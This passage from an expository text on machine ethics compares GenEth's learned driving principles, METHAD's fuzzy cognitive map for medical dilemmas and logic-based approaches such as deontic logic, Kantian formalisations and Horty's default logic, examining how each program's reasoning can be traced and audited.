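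The four-case principle does even worse on case 6. The reverse of that case is (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which the second clause accepts because it allows a loss of up to 3 on preventing harm. The program would therefore leave the driver in control with a person directly in front of the car. The bound of −3 came from the bale of hay in case 4, where the program raised the bound just far enough to exclude a loss of 4. This is a failure of validation rather than a coding error, because the principle agrees with all four cases, as the specification requires.

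From all six cases, GenEth learned a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

- it is better on staying in lane by at least 1;
- it is better on preventing collisions by at least 1;
- it is better on preventing harm by at least 1;
- it is better on keeping within the speed limit by at least 1 and worse on preventing harm by no more than 1;
- it is worse by no more than 1 on each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

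Case 5 now passes the fourth clause and case 6 passes the third. The reverse of each fails all five clauses, so the program takes control in both cases. A reader can work this out from the printed numbers alone, and can also find an error in the paper, which assigns case 1 to the fourth clause and case 5 to the fifth when the list shows the opposite.

### What a readable principle reveals

GenEth's trace of a decision is unusually complete because it can show both the clause that applied and the training cases that produced that clause. An outsider who thinks the car was wrong to take over from a speeding driver can find the training case behind that decision, case 5, and dispute the ethicists' judgement about it.

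GenEth also helps ethicists find where they disagree. If two cases have identical numbers and opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of scores. Case 4 required a wider range because a scale from −1 to 1 could not express how serious the danger was.

The five clauses are so short that their weaknesses are easy to find. The only example of taking control from a driver just for speeding had a difference of 4 on speed, yet the fourth clause requires a difference of only 1. If an ethicist scored a mildly speeding driver at −1 and taking control at 1, the difference would be 2 and the car would take over. Many drivers would find this intolerable. The clause is this broad because GenEth looks for the most general principle that fits its cases.

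A more serious problem arises if the car can avoid hitting a person only by leaving its lane. Suppose taking control and swerving scores (0, −1, −1, 0, 2) and leaving the driver in control scores (0, 1, 1, 0, −2). Swerving is better by 4 on preventing harm, so it satisfies the third clause. But leaving the driver in control is better by 2 on staying in lane, so it satisfies the first. Each action counts as preferable to the other, which in GenEth amounts to a tie between leaving a lane and hitting someone.

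Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle based on so few cases won't cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and they expect further cases to refine it. A case like this one would force the program to add a bound on harm to the first clause, but someone would have to think of the case first.

Weights alone can settle the six driving cases, without a principle made up of clauses. A weight of 2 each for staying in lane and preventing harm, and 1 for each of the other duties, gives the ethicists' verdict in all six cases and would also make the car swerve. Clauses can express relationships that weights can't, but they make it easier to produce a rule that fits the examples and fails elsewhere.

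### Testing the program against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

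About 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, which its principle must fit by design. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with every answer. The other four disagreed with three, three, four and seven answers, so they agreed in 95 of 112 judgements, or about 85%. That is still high, and their answers to the training cases are some evidence that other ethicists share the project's judgements.

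Anderson and Anderson describe the test as verifying the principles. In the terms used here, it is a limited form of validation, because it compares verdicts but not the reasons for them. The ethicists never had to say whether they accepted the clauses. Someone could agree with the program about all six driving cases and still strongly object to its treating staying in lane as a sufficient reason to prefer an action.

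The ethicists disagreed most about whether to try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is the problem MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson think an autonomous system is less likely to be given this decision because it is so sensitive, and they believe machines shouldn't make decisions that ethicists disagree about. That policy is reasonable for a car, but a hospital looking for ethical advice mostly wants it for disputed cases.

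### METHAD and its weighted connections

METHAD covers a wider range of medical dilemmas than MedEthEx, including abortion, consent in minors, advance directives and futile treatment. In each case it advises for or against a medical intervention.

The user enters up to 20 inputs. Some describe the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment. For beneficence, the user enters the expected gains in length and quality of life and how likely they are, and sets a slider to show whether length or quality matters more to the patient. For non-maleficence, the user enters the possible losses, their likelihood and the patient's willingness to take the risk.

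The inputs for autonomy follow the order in which doctors usually look for a patient's wishes. The user first rates the patient's capacity to decide as full, moderate, marginal or absent. If capacity is impaired, the user rates how well an advance directive fits the present decision, and then how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows them, the recommendation should depend on beneficence and non-maleficence alone.

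METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by weighted connections. A node can stand for a fact about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, or for a principle such as autonomy. Raising one node's value raises the value of another if the connection between them is positive and lowers it if the connection is negative. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Three principles and the output take up four of the nodes, which leaves at most 17 for the 20 inputs. The inputs therefore can't each have their own node, and a full trace would have to show how the program combines them.

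At each step, the program calculates a sum for every node by adding up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. An S-shaped function then maps the sum to a new value between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values stop changing. The output node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

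Meier and colleagues explain this step in words. A common equation for such maps, which *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses in a different medical system, is

new value = S(old value + sum, over all influencing nodes, of (value × weight))

where S is the S-shaped function. A usual choice is S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns 0 into 0.5, large positive numbers into nearly 1 and large negative numbers into nearly 0.

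Suppose that only two nodes influence the output and that their values stay fixed. The benefit node has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 0.72. The competent-refusal node has a value of 1 and a weight of −1, so it contributes −1. The sum is −0.28. If the program applies S to this sum alone, the output is 0.43, which is against treatment. If it also adds the output node's previous value to the sum at each step before applying S, as the equation does, the output settles at 0.57, which favours treatment.

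These weights are invented, but the example shows why a description in words doesn't fully specify a program. Meier and colleagues mention only the incoming values, so one programmer could reasonably leave out the old value, while another, following the common equation, would include it. Their programs would then give opposite advice about the same patient. The designers refer readers to a companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (2022), for implementation details.

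### Finding the weights

A programmer could set the weights by hand, but the designers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights. It then keeps the sets whose recommendations come closest to the desired ones, combines them into new sets and occasionally makes a random change. It repeats these steps until the results are good enough or stop improving.

The designers considered taking the desired recommendations from court rulings, public surveys or the decisions of clinical ethics committees. They rejected rulings because courts consider factors that don't matter to medical ethics, and surveys because the public couldn't take in all the details of each case. They chose 69 committee cases from published collections. Where a source gave no preferred solution, ethicists at their institute specified what a committee would most likely decide. The designers also added variations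 that changed only one value, so that the program could learn how much that value mattered.

METHAD is harder to audit than GenEth in one respect. An auditor can trace a clause in GenEth back to a particular case, but can't do this with a weight in METHAD, because the genetic algorithm adjusts all the weights at once to fit all the cases. The auditor can still read each weight and check whether it has the expected sign and a plausible size.

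To test the program on unfamiliar cases, the designers trained it on two thirds of the 69 cases and tested it on the rest, keeping the same mix of case types in both sets. They did this with three different splits, training ten models on each, and counted any output of 0.5 or more as approval. On average, the models' outputs matched the ethicists' judgments on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The outputs differed from the desired values by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

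| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Each test set held only about 23 cases, including about one of the three mental health cases, so the figures for single categories mean little. The overall 75% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a program that always gave the more common answer might be right well over half the time. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, considers 75% a good result for a pilot study but says that clinical use would require much closer agreement.

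Closer agreement might not be enough either. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer in scans. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training includes scans of cancers that radiologists missed and later tests confirmed. No such test exists for ethical verdicts, so a program that learns only from committees' verdicts can at best imitate the committees, including their mistakes.

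Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also consider METHAD's training cases rather obvious. An unconscious adult should fairly clearly have painful emergency surgery if it will probably save his life. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, and the trade-offs that are right in the first case may be wrong in the second. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that pooling the verdicts of many committees might correct for the failings of any one of them, although pooling wouldn't correct a mistake that most committees make. They also accept that even a program that only imitates a committee could help when there is no time to consult a real one.

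### The patients who refused treatment

METHAD consistently overrated the case for treating competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. Its outputs were 0.3 to 0.6 too high, so a case that should have scored 0.1 would score between 0.4 and 0.7. A score of 0.5 or more was advice to treat the patient against her will.

The designers traced the error to their training cases. In many of these, the right choice was a treatment with large benefits and few side effects. Meier explains that patients usually want such treatments too, so autonomy and beneficence supported the same decision in the vast majority of cases. The program had very little evidence about which should prevail when they conflicted, and it learned to favor beneficence.

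The designers responded by adding variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor. In one later example, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The output first rises sharply because of the medical benefit, then falls as the patient's capacity takes effect, and ends against treatment. Refusals had the highest agreement of any category in the reported test.

This is good evidence that the repair helped, but more examples can't guarantee that the program will respect every competent refusal. Some untried combination of a huge benefit and a tiny risk might still push the output above 0.5. A programmer could guarantee it by adding a rule that overrides the network and returns 0 whenever a competent adult refuses. The designers considered rule-based methods but found them too rigid for medical ethics as a whole, because cases are rarely clear-cut and a full set of rules would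 be long and convoluted. A program could still use a fixed rule for one settled question and a network for the rest.

Even this rule would require thinking about exceptions. Meier holds that a competent woman's refusal of a caesarean section differs from an ordinary refusal, because the duty to avoid harm to the baby may outweigh her autonomy. Many doctors and lawyers would disagree, but with a written rule they would at least know what they were disagreeing about. In a network, the combined effect of several weights might determine the answer without anyone having decided it.

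### Why METHAD leaves out justice

METHAD's designers left out justice, one of the four principles, because there is no agreement on what a fair distribution of care is. Egalitarians stress equal access, libertarians stress individual choice, communitarians stress the welfare of the group, and utilitarians disagree with all three. Countries also differ, and the designers contrast the British health service, which provides care to everyone and considers how many years of good-quality life a treatment adds, with the American tradition of making people responsible for protecting their own health. Any formula for justice would have built one country's health policy into the program.

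METHAD therefore considers one patient at a time, and its user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much. In the earlier example of a ward with one course left, it could advise on whether treatment would be good for each patient, but it couldn't choose between them. This omission is easy to see, which makes it less dangerous than a hidden assumption. It still affects the advice, because a recommendation to treat takes no account of who would go without.

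Coin and Dubljević (2022) argue in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* that leaving out fairness tilts METHAD towards consequences, and so towards intervening. They add that the program in effect counts outcomes twice, as benefits under beneficence and as harms under non-maleficence. The second point is weaker because benefits and harms push the output in opposite directions, so a separate principle for each needn't favour treatment.

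Coin and Dubljević prefer the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which draws on virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. It gives the agent, the deed and the consequences each a rating from −2 to +2, and uses 0 when information is missing. The model predicts that people will judge an action positively if all three ratings are positive and negatively if all three are negative.

They would first let machines decide only in such unambiguous cases. That is a cautious start, but it avoids the problem of weighing duties. In one of their scenarios, a rescue robot in a collapsed building amputates a trapped person's leg without consent and gets two people out alive. The deed is arguably bad and the consequences are good, so the program would need a rule for mixed ratings, which agreement about the clear cases doesn't provide.

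### Are the numbers too precise?

Meier gives 0.13 and 0.97 as examples of METHAD's output. Figures like these depend on ratings that careful people could dispute, even though they look like measurements. Coin and Dubljević object that many of METHAD's inputs are subjective, so its recommendation will vary with the person who enters them.

The two-node example above shows how this could happen. With a fully competent refusal rated at 1, and no old value in the sum, the output was 0.43. If another doctor considers the same patient only moderately capable and the program converts that rating to 0.67, the refusal contributes −0.67 and the output rises to 0.51. The second decimal place adds no information about the patient, but the advice switches from respecting the refusal to overriding it because two doctors chose adjacent options on a form.

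Coin and Dubljević also complain that METHAD's output has no neutral midpoint. The designers count the midpoint, 0.5, as approval. Exact ties will be rare, so this alone can't cause much bias. The bigger problem is that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite verdicts, even though the average error on unfamiliar cases is 0.23.

The designers see the fine scale as an advantage. From an output near 0.5, the user can see that a case needs a more careful look, whereas a program that returned only "treat" or "don't treat" would make a close call look the same as an obvious one. They chose a fuzzy cognitive map because it can work with vague and uncertain information. For quality of life, the user enters a score from whichever established questionnaire suits the patient's illness, and ideally the patient helps to fill it in.

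They are right that hiding the number would make matters worse. But an output near 0.5 is a useful warning only if the program's mistakes are concentrated there. The early errors about competent refusals were as large as 0.6, so a case that should have scored 0.1 could have scored 0.7 and looked fairly safe. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of ethicists would approve, or that the recommendation is 70% likely to be right. Someone would have to compare the program's scores with the judgements of many ethicists on many new cases before the number could be read in such a way.

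There may also be no fixed weights for the program to discover. *The four principles*, a 2012 study, used abstract questions to measure how much importance people attached to different principles of medical ethics. They gave non-maleficence about twice the weight of any other principle, but these weights didn't predict what the same people chose in specific scenarios. The researchers suggest that the scenarios may not have presented clear enough conflicts, so the result isn't decisive. It does support the decision to learn from cases instead of asking ethicists for weights directly. It also suggests that the importance of a principle may change with the situation. If so, any single set of weights would be wrong in some situations.

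A program's weights can still be useful to people who disagree with them. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues imagine a committee that rejects a program's recommendation because it thinks beneficence should count for more in that case. Because the members can see the program's weights, they can say exactly where their own weighting differs and why. For this purpose, the weights only need to be an accurate record of what the program did.

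## How can a program derive obligations by logic?

A rule that hospital staff must never treat a competent adult who refuses doesn't need any weights. A programmer can write it as a formula, add the facts of a case as further formulas, and have a program work out what follows. The verdict is then a theorem, meaning a statement that the program derives from the rules and facts by fixed steps. For a patient called Ana, the derivation takes five lines:

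1. For every patient *x*, if *x* is competent and refuses treatment, it is obligatory not to treat *x*. (rule)
2. Ana is competent. (fact)
3. Ana refuses treatment. (fact)
4. If Ana is competent and refuses treatment, it is obligatory not to treat Ana. (line 1, with Ana in place of *x*)
5. It is obligatory not to treat Ana. (from lines 2, 3 and 4)

This proof is the trace. Each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a named step, so an outsider can check it by hand or with a separate checking program. The program that found the proof may have tried thousands of useless steps first, but the five lines support the verdict on their own. Anyone who rejects line 5 has to reject one of the first three lines.

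### A logic of obligation

Ordinary logic has no rules for the phrase "it is obligatory that". Deontic logic supplies them. Its simplest version, standard deontic logic, writes O*p* for "it ought to be that *p*". With → for "implies", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", it adds three principles to ordinary logic:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If *p* ought to imply *q*, and *p* ought to be the case, then *q* ought to be the case.
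- D: ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*). A statement and its opposite can't both be obligatory.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

An act is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Logicians explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, where everyone does everything they should.

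Principle D is a poor fit for Ross's prima facie duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and comes across an accident has a duty to go to the meeting and a duty to stay and help. A programmer who enters both as O gets a contradiction. O is better suited to the final verdict, so something else has to settle the conflict first.

### After a company breaks the law

Standard deontic logic also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when somebody breaks another obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out the problem in 1963. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives an example from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law.

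A company holds data about a European called Peter. The regulation requires the company to process the data lawfully, and to erase it if the processing was unlawful. A separate agreement requires the company to keep the data if the processing was lawful. The company has processed the data unlawfully. Let *L* stand for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and *E* for "the company erases Peter's data".

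| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*L* | the regulation |
| 2 | ¬*L* → O*E* | the regulation |
| 3 | O(*L* → ¬*E*) | the agreement |
| 4 | ¬*L* | the facts |
| 5 | O*E* | lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | O(*L* → ¬*E*) → (O*L* → O¬*E*) | K |
| 7 | O*L* → O¬*E* | lines 3 and 6 |
| 8 | O¬*E* | lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | O*E* ∧ O¬*E* | lines 5 and 8 |
| 10 | ¬(O*E* ∧ O¬*E*) | D |

Lines 9 and 10 contradict each other, although the four premises sound compatible in English. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Benzmüller and colleagues entered these premises in Isabelle/HOL, a program for building and checking proofs, in a file that also contained the name Mary. The program proved that killing Mary was obligatory.

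Removing D would make the program consistent but would not solve the problem. The printed proof about Mary doesn't use D, and a program that has both O*E* and O¬*E* can still use K to make every statement obligatory, because *E* and ¬*E* together imply any statement.

A programmer could try rewriting a premise. Changing line 2 to O(¬*L* → *E*) removes the contradiction, but also the duty to erase. The new line is also redundant, because it follows from O*L*. Changing line 3 to *L* → O¬*E* keeps the duty to erase. But for Peter's data, the new line follows simply from the company having broken the law, as does "if the company processed the data lawfully, it ought to sell it". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* mentions both kinds of failure, in which the formulas either contradict each other or are not independent even though the English sentences are. Some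 of the solutions it surveys change the obligation operator or the "if", while others add agents or time.

### An operator for second-best outcomes

One solution is to build the condition into the operator. O(*q*/*p*) means that *q* is obligatory given *p*. In system E, a logic by the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist, a ranking of worlds from better to worse determines whether this is true. O(*q*/*p*) holds if *q* is true in all the best worlds where *p* is true. The worlds in the data-protection case might have this ranking:

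1. The company processes the data lawfully and keeps it.
2. It processes the data lawfully and erases it.
3. It processes the data unlawfully and erases it.
4. It processes the data unlawfully and keeps it.

The first world is the best overall, so lawful processing is obligatory. It is also the best of the lawful worlds, so given lawful processing, the company ought to keep the data. The third is the best of the unlawful worlds, so given unlawful processing, the company ought to erase the data. All three obligations hold at once, even though the company is now in the third or fourth world.

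When Benzmüller and colleagues repeated their tests in system E, a program called Nitpick found a model, a situation where all the premises are true, which shows that the premises are consistent. It also found a model where killing Mary was not obligatory. The theorem provers looked for a contradiction but ran out of time, which proves little by itself.

They didn't test whether the company must now erase the data. To get the right answer, the programmer has to include the breach in the condition. The answer is then yes, because O(*E*/¬*L*) is one of the premises. Without that condition, O*E* is about the best world of all, where the company obeyed the law and kept the data, so a program could prove O¬*E* and tell the company to keep data it should erase.

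The duty to erase data after unlawful processing doesn't automatically carry over to a case where a court has also ordered the company to preserve it. This is useful because it leaves room for exceptions, but someone must decide which other facts, if any, to include.

### Trying out different logics

Because no single deontic logic suits every purpose, Benzmüller and colleagues designed LogiKEy, a method for trying out several. They translate each one into higher-order logic, a language expressive enough to describe properties and functions as well as individual things. This lets them use existing theorem provers instead of writing a new one for each logic.

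The translation turns each sentence into a function that returns true or false for each world. O(*q*/*p*) becomes the statement that *q* is true at every best world where *p* is true, meaning every such world that is at least as good as all worlds where *p* is true. All of system E takes about 30 lines of code. A separate proof on paper shows that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

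| Layer | What people choose | What the software can test |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | the obligation operator, what "better" means, any additions for time or knowledge | whether the logic is consistent and which principles follow from it |
| Domain theory | the rules, the concepts to represent, the reading of vague terms | whether the rules conflict and whether a particular duty follows |
| Application | which decisions to check, and where in the system | whether sample questions get the expected answers quickly enough |

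A technical choice in the first layer can affect what people ought to do. For example, the programmer may assume that "at least as good as" is transitive: if world A is at least as good as world B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Isabelle proves that this assumption implies another principle, that a duty that applies given *p* still applies given *p* and *r*, unless *p* makes it obligatory that *r* is false. So if unlawful processing creates a duty to erase, that duty still applies when there is also a court order, unless the unlawful processing makes it obligatory that there be no such order. A hospital or company using the software would probably never hear about this assumption.

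In the application layer, Benzmüller and colleagues suggest having one part of an AI system propose actions and a separate ethical reasoner check them against the rules before the system carries them out. The part that proposes actions could be a neural network that nobody understands. The check would still rest on a proof, provided the description of the proposed action was accurate.

They also report a much more ambitious test, in which David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. He starts from "I act for some purpose", infers that the purpose is good for me and that I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, and concludes that I have a right to them, as does everyone else who acts for a purpose. The provers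 found minor problems, which the two researchers fixed, and then verified the whole derivation.

The derivation depends on axioms about goodness, agency and interference, so it doesn't prove that Gewirth was right. But readers can see which axioms each step uses. Someone who doubts that needing freedom gives a person a right to it can find the assumptions that connect the need to the right, which is harder to do with Gewirth's prose.

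### Kant's universal law test

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims they could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "when I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan". Kant said universalising a wrong maxim leads to a contradiction, but philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction he meant.

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act once everyone adopted it. This rules out false promises, since there would be no practice of promising left to exploit. It does not easily rule out murder, which would still be possible if everyone did it. On the practical reading, which the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat the maxim's purpose. Someone who kills a rival to get a secure job would not be secure if everyone did the same.

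*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) formalises the practical reading in about 100 lines of Isabelle code, which builds on a conditional deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. A maxim consists of circumstances *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*.

- A person wills a maxim if, whenever *C* holds, that person does *A*.
- The maxim is effective if *G* comes about exactly when the person wills the maxim.
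- The maxim is not universalisable if it would not be effective when everyone willed it.
- A well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

"Everyone" includes the person whose maxim it is, so the test is whether *G* would still come about if everyone willed the maxim. The restriction to well-formed maxims excludes cases such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh discovered while writing the program that the logic was inconsistent without this restriction, which had not come from the literature on Kant.

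Singh's first application is a proof that lying is wrong. The proof defines lying as knowingly saying something false with a goal that requires somebody to believe it. It also relies on a fact about people, that if everyone falsely asserted a particular statement, nobody would believe it. The liar's goal would therefore fail if everyone willed the liar's maxim, so lying is prohibited. The program also proves that joking is permissible, defining joking as saying something false with a goal that doesn't require belief.

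Another application is the problem of the murderer at the door, who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Korsgaard thinks you may lie to him if he is concealing his plans, because your maxim is then to lie to a liar. Singh supplies three common-sense assumptions from Korsgaard's argument, including that people don't believe statements they think are lies, and the program proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the proof uses none of the three. A reader who saw only the verdict would probably assume that the program had followed Korsgaard's reasoning, but the proof makes it easy to see that it didn't.

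Singh also wrote eight tests based on the philosophical literature. They check, for example, that obligations never contradict each other and that the program can prohibit acts of violence as well as broken promises. Singh's formalisation passes all eight, an earlier one by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the underlying logic alone passes none. Singh's result isn't surprising, because he used these tests while developing the program.

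None of the eight tests checks whether the program wrongly prohibits harmless acts. Suppose a hospital visitor comes at seven in the morning to avoid the queue for the lift. If everyone did this, there would be a queue at seven, and coming early would no longer avoid it. Given that fact, the program would prohibit the early visit by the same steps it uses to prohibit the lie. Objections of this kind to Kant's test are familiar, and a program that follows the test exactly will make the same mistakes.

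*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) represents the practical contradiction differently. A maxim consists of an act and a purpose, and anyone who wills it must regard the act as a cause of the purpose. To test a maxim, the agent imagines a world where everyone with that purpose acts the same way, and wills the maxim in that world. If the agent would have to will both that the act causes the purpose and that it doesn't, the maxim is impermissible. The purpose can therefore change the verdict on an act. If Karli stabs Jan to death because both are candidates for the same job, her maxim fails the test. If Karli is a surgeon and cuts Jan, with Jan's consent, to save Jan's life, her maxim passes.

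Olson works through three cases, each with its own background facts.

| Maxim | Facts that Olson supplies |
|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Somebody else wants travel money too. A promise gets the money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. |
| Murder the other candidate to get a secure job | Murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. Somebody else wants to be hired over the murderer. |
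| Never help anyone, to have more leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can stay alive without help from someone else. |

The last fact about promises is far too strong. In Olson's version a single false promise destroys trust, but real trust survives many broken promises. The agent's own false promise would therefore produce the contradiction even if nobody else made one, so the test doesn't need the universal law, which is supposed to be central to Kant's test. Olson recognises that "all" and "some" can't express how promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". An auditor can find this flaw by reading three premises, but might never find a similar mistake in a network of weights.

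### When one reason defeats another

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, gives an exact account of how defeasible rules, or defaults, compete. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, he explains that a default has a premise and a conclusion, and that a reason is the premise of a default that applies. Some defaults have priority over others. In the standard example, Tweety is a penguin. Birds fly by default and penguins don't, and because the second default is stronger, Tweety doesn't fly.

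Ana's case has the same structure. Default 1 is "if a treatment would help, give it". Default 2 is "if a competent patient refuses a treatment, don't give it", and it has priority. The treatment would help Ana, and she refuses it. The program considers every set of defaults that it might rely on, which Horty calls scenarios. Within a scenario, it uses these definitions:

- A default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
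- A default is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- A default is defeated if a stronger triggered default has a conclusion that contradicts its own.
- A default is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition that excludes circular cases, such as a default that supports *A* only if *A* is already assumed.

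| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither default | none | 1 | 2 | no |
| Default 1 only | 2 | 1 | none | no |
| Default 2 only | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Both defaults | 1 and 2 | 1 | none | no |

Both defaults are triggered in every scenario, but only the third scenario is stable, so the program concludes that the staff should not treat Ana. The trace also shows the reason to treat her and what defeated it. If she later withdraws her refusal, default 2 no longer applies, default 1 becomes binding, and nobody has to change the rules.

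If neither of two conflicting defaults has priority, there can be two stable scenarios. Suppose a nurse has promised to sit with each of two patients at three o'clock. A program could pick a scenario at random, report both duties, or report only what follows in both scenarios, which is that she should sit with at least one of them. Reporting both duties would cause a contradiction in standard deontic logic, but here it just records that she has a dilemma.

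Relying on what the scenarios share is also risky. Horty imagines someone who wants to put down a deposit on a yacht but can afford the rest only if he inherits half a million dollars. His brother says that only their mother will leave him that much, and his sister says that only their father will. Both siblings are reliable, and he will get the money if either is right. But their reports conflict, so both may be wrong, and he would be rash to pay the deposit.

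Horty also distinguishes defeating a reason from excluding it. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a father, Colin, is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school is good, but sending him there would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests, so his promise excludes the effect on public education, however strong a reason it would otherwise be.

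If a program excludes a reason by lowering its weight below some threshold, it can wrongly exclude other reasons too. Horty once proposed a similar method. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should now obey the captain. But if the program lowered the major's authority below the threshold, the captain's would also be below it, because a captain has less authority than a major.

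Exclusion is also relevant to Jonathan Dancy's particularism, which Horty discusses in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). For example, a program could contain one default to return a borrowed book to the lender and another that excludes the first if the lender stole the book. Having borrowed the book then stops being a reason to return it to the lender, as Dancy thinks it should, but general rules still determine when this happens.

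### Following events over time

Many moral rules depend on an action's consequences. The event calculus is a method for representing those consequences. A programmer lists the conditions that can change, the events that start or end them, and when those events happen. A condition continues to hold until an event ends it, so the programmer does not have to write down everything that an action leaves unchanged.

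Programmers can run such a description in answer set programming, a language of if–then rules. The computer looks for answer sets, which are collections of statements that fit all the rules and contain only what the rules support. If the programmer allows a choice of actions, each action can produce its own answer set, with its own history of events.

Suppose a nurse can either give a drug or wait. The patient is in pain but has competently refused the drug, and one dose is in stock. In the answer set for giving the drug, the patient is free of pain, the stock is empty and the nurse has overridden the refusal. In the answer set for waiting, the patient is still in pain, the dose is still in stock and the nurse has respected the refusal.

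The programmer can now add a moral principle as a separate group of rules. A principle of avoiding the worst outcome makes waiting impermissible if the programmer ranks pain as worse than an empty shelf, while a principle of never overriding a competent refusal makes giving the drug impermissible. The two programs predict the same outcomes, so their different verdicts must come from the moral rules.

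Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used answer set programming and the event calculus to compare moral theories in this way. Zhong and colleagues list six principles that Berreby's group modelled in 2017, including Kant's categorical imperative, act and rule utilitarianism, and a ban on purely detrimental actions. In 2015, the group modelled the doctrine of double effect, which judges intended harm differently from harm caused as a side effect.

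In answer set programming, "not" usually means that the program can't derive a statement, rather than that the statement is false. A rule such as "an action is permissible if it is not impermissible" therefore permits any action that the program can't show to be impermissible, even when relevant facts are missing. If nobody recorded the patient's refusal, the program would permit the nurse to give the drug. Olson's test has the same weakness, because it permits any maxim that leads to no contradiction. If the programmer left out the fact that promises work only when people believe them, the test would permit the false promise. A hospital could guard against missing records by having the program permit treatment only if the patient's consent is recorded, but staff might then have to delay urgent treatment while they recorded it.

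### Turning a situation into formulas

Proofs start from formulas that somebody has to write. Singh says the Kantian program isn't ready for deployment, partly because it has no component for turning a real situation into a maxim. A military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory would need to describe its plan in a maxim that mentions the war, the hospital next door and the aim of ending the fighting quickly. If the description left out the hospital, the program would be evaluating a different maxim.

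A dishonest user could exploit this. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes Singh's test because so few people have that name that the lies would still work. A person can see that the name is irrelevant, but the program has no definition of relevance. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent such tailoring, but users can still tailor the description of the act. If Karli, the agent in Olson's examples, truthfully describes murdering Jan as destroying a collection of cells, the test may permit it. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, which the test was supposed to make less necessary.

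LogiKEy doesn't solve this problem either. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that legal texts contain open-textured terms, and they recommend that logicians, lawyers, ethicists and practitioners use the provers to see what follows from different definitions. In the data-protection example, the programmer typed in a single true-or-false statement about whether the company processed Peter's data lawfully. In a real dispute, lawyers might argue over that statement for months before the proof could begin.

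## How can a program tell harm used as a means from a side effect?

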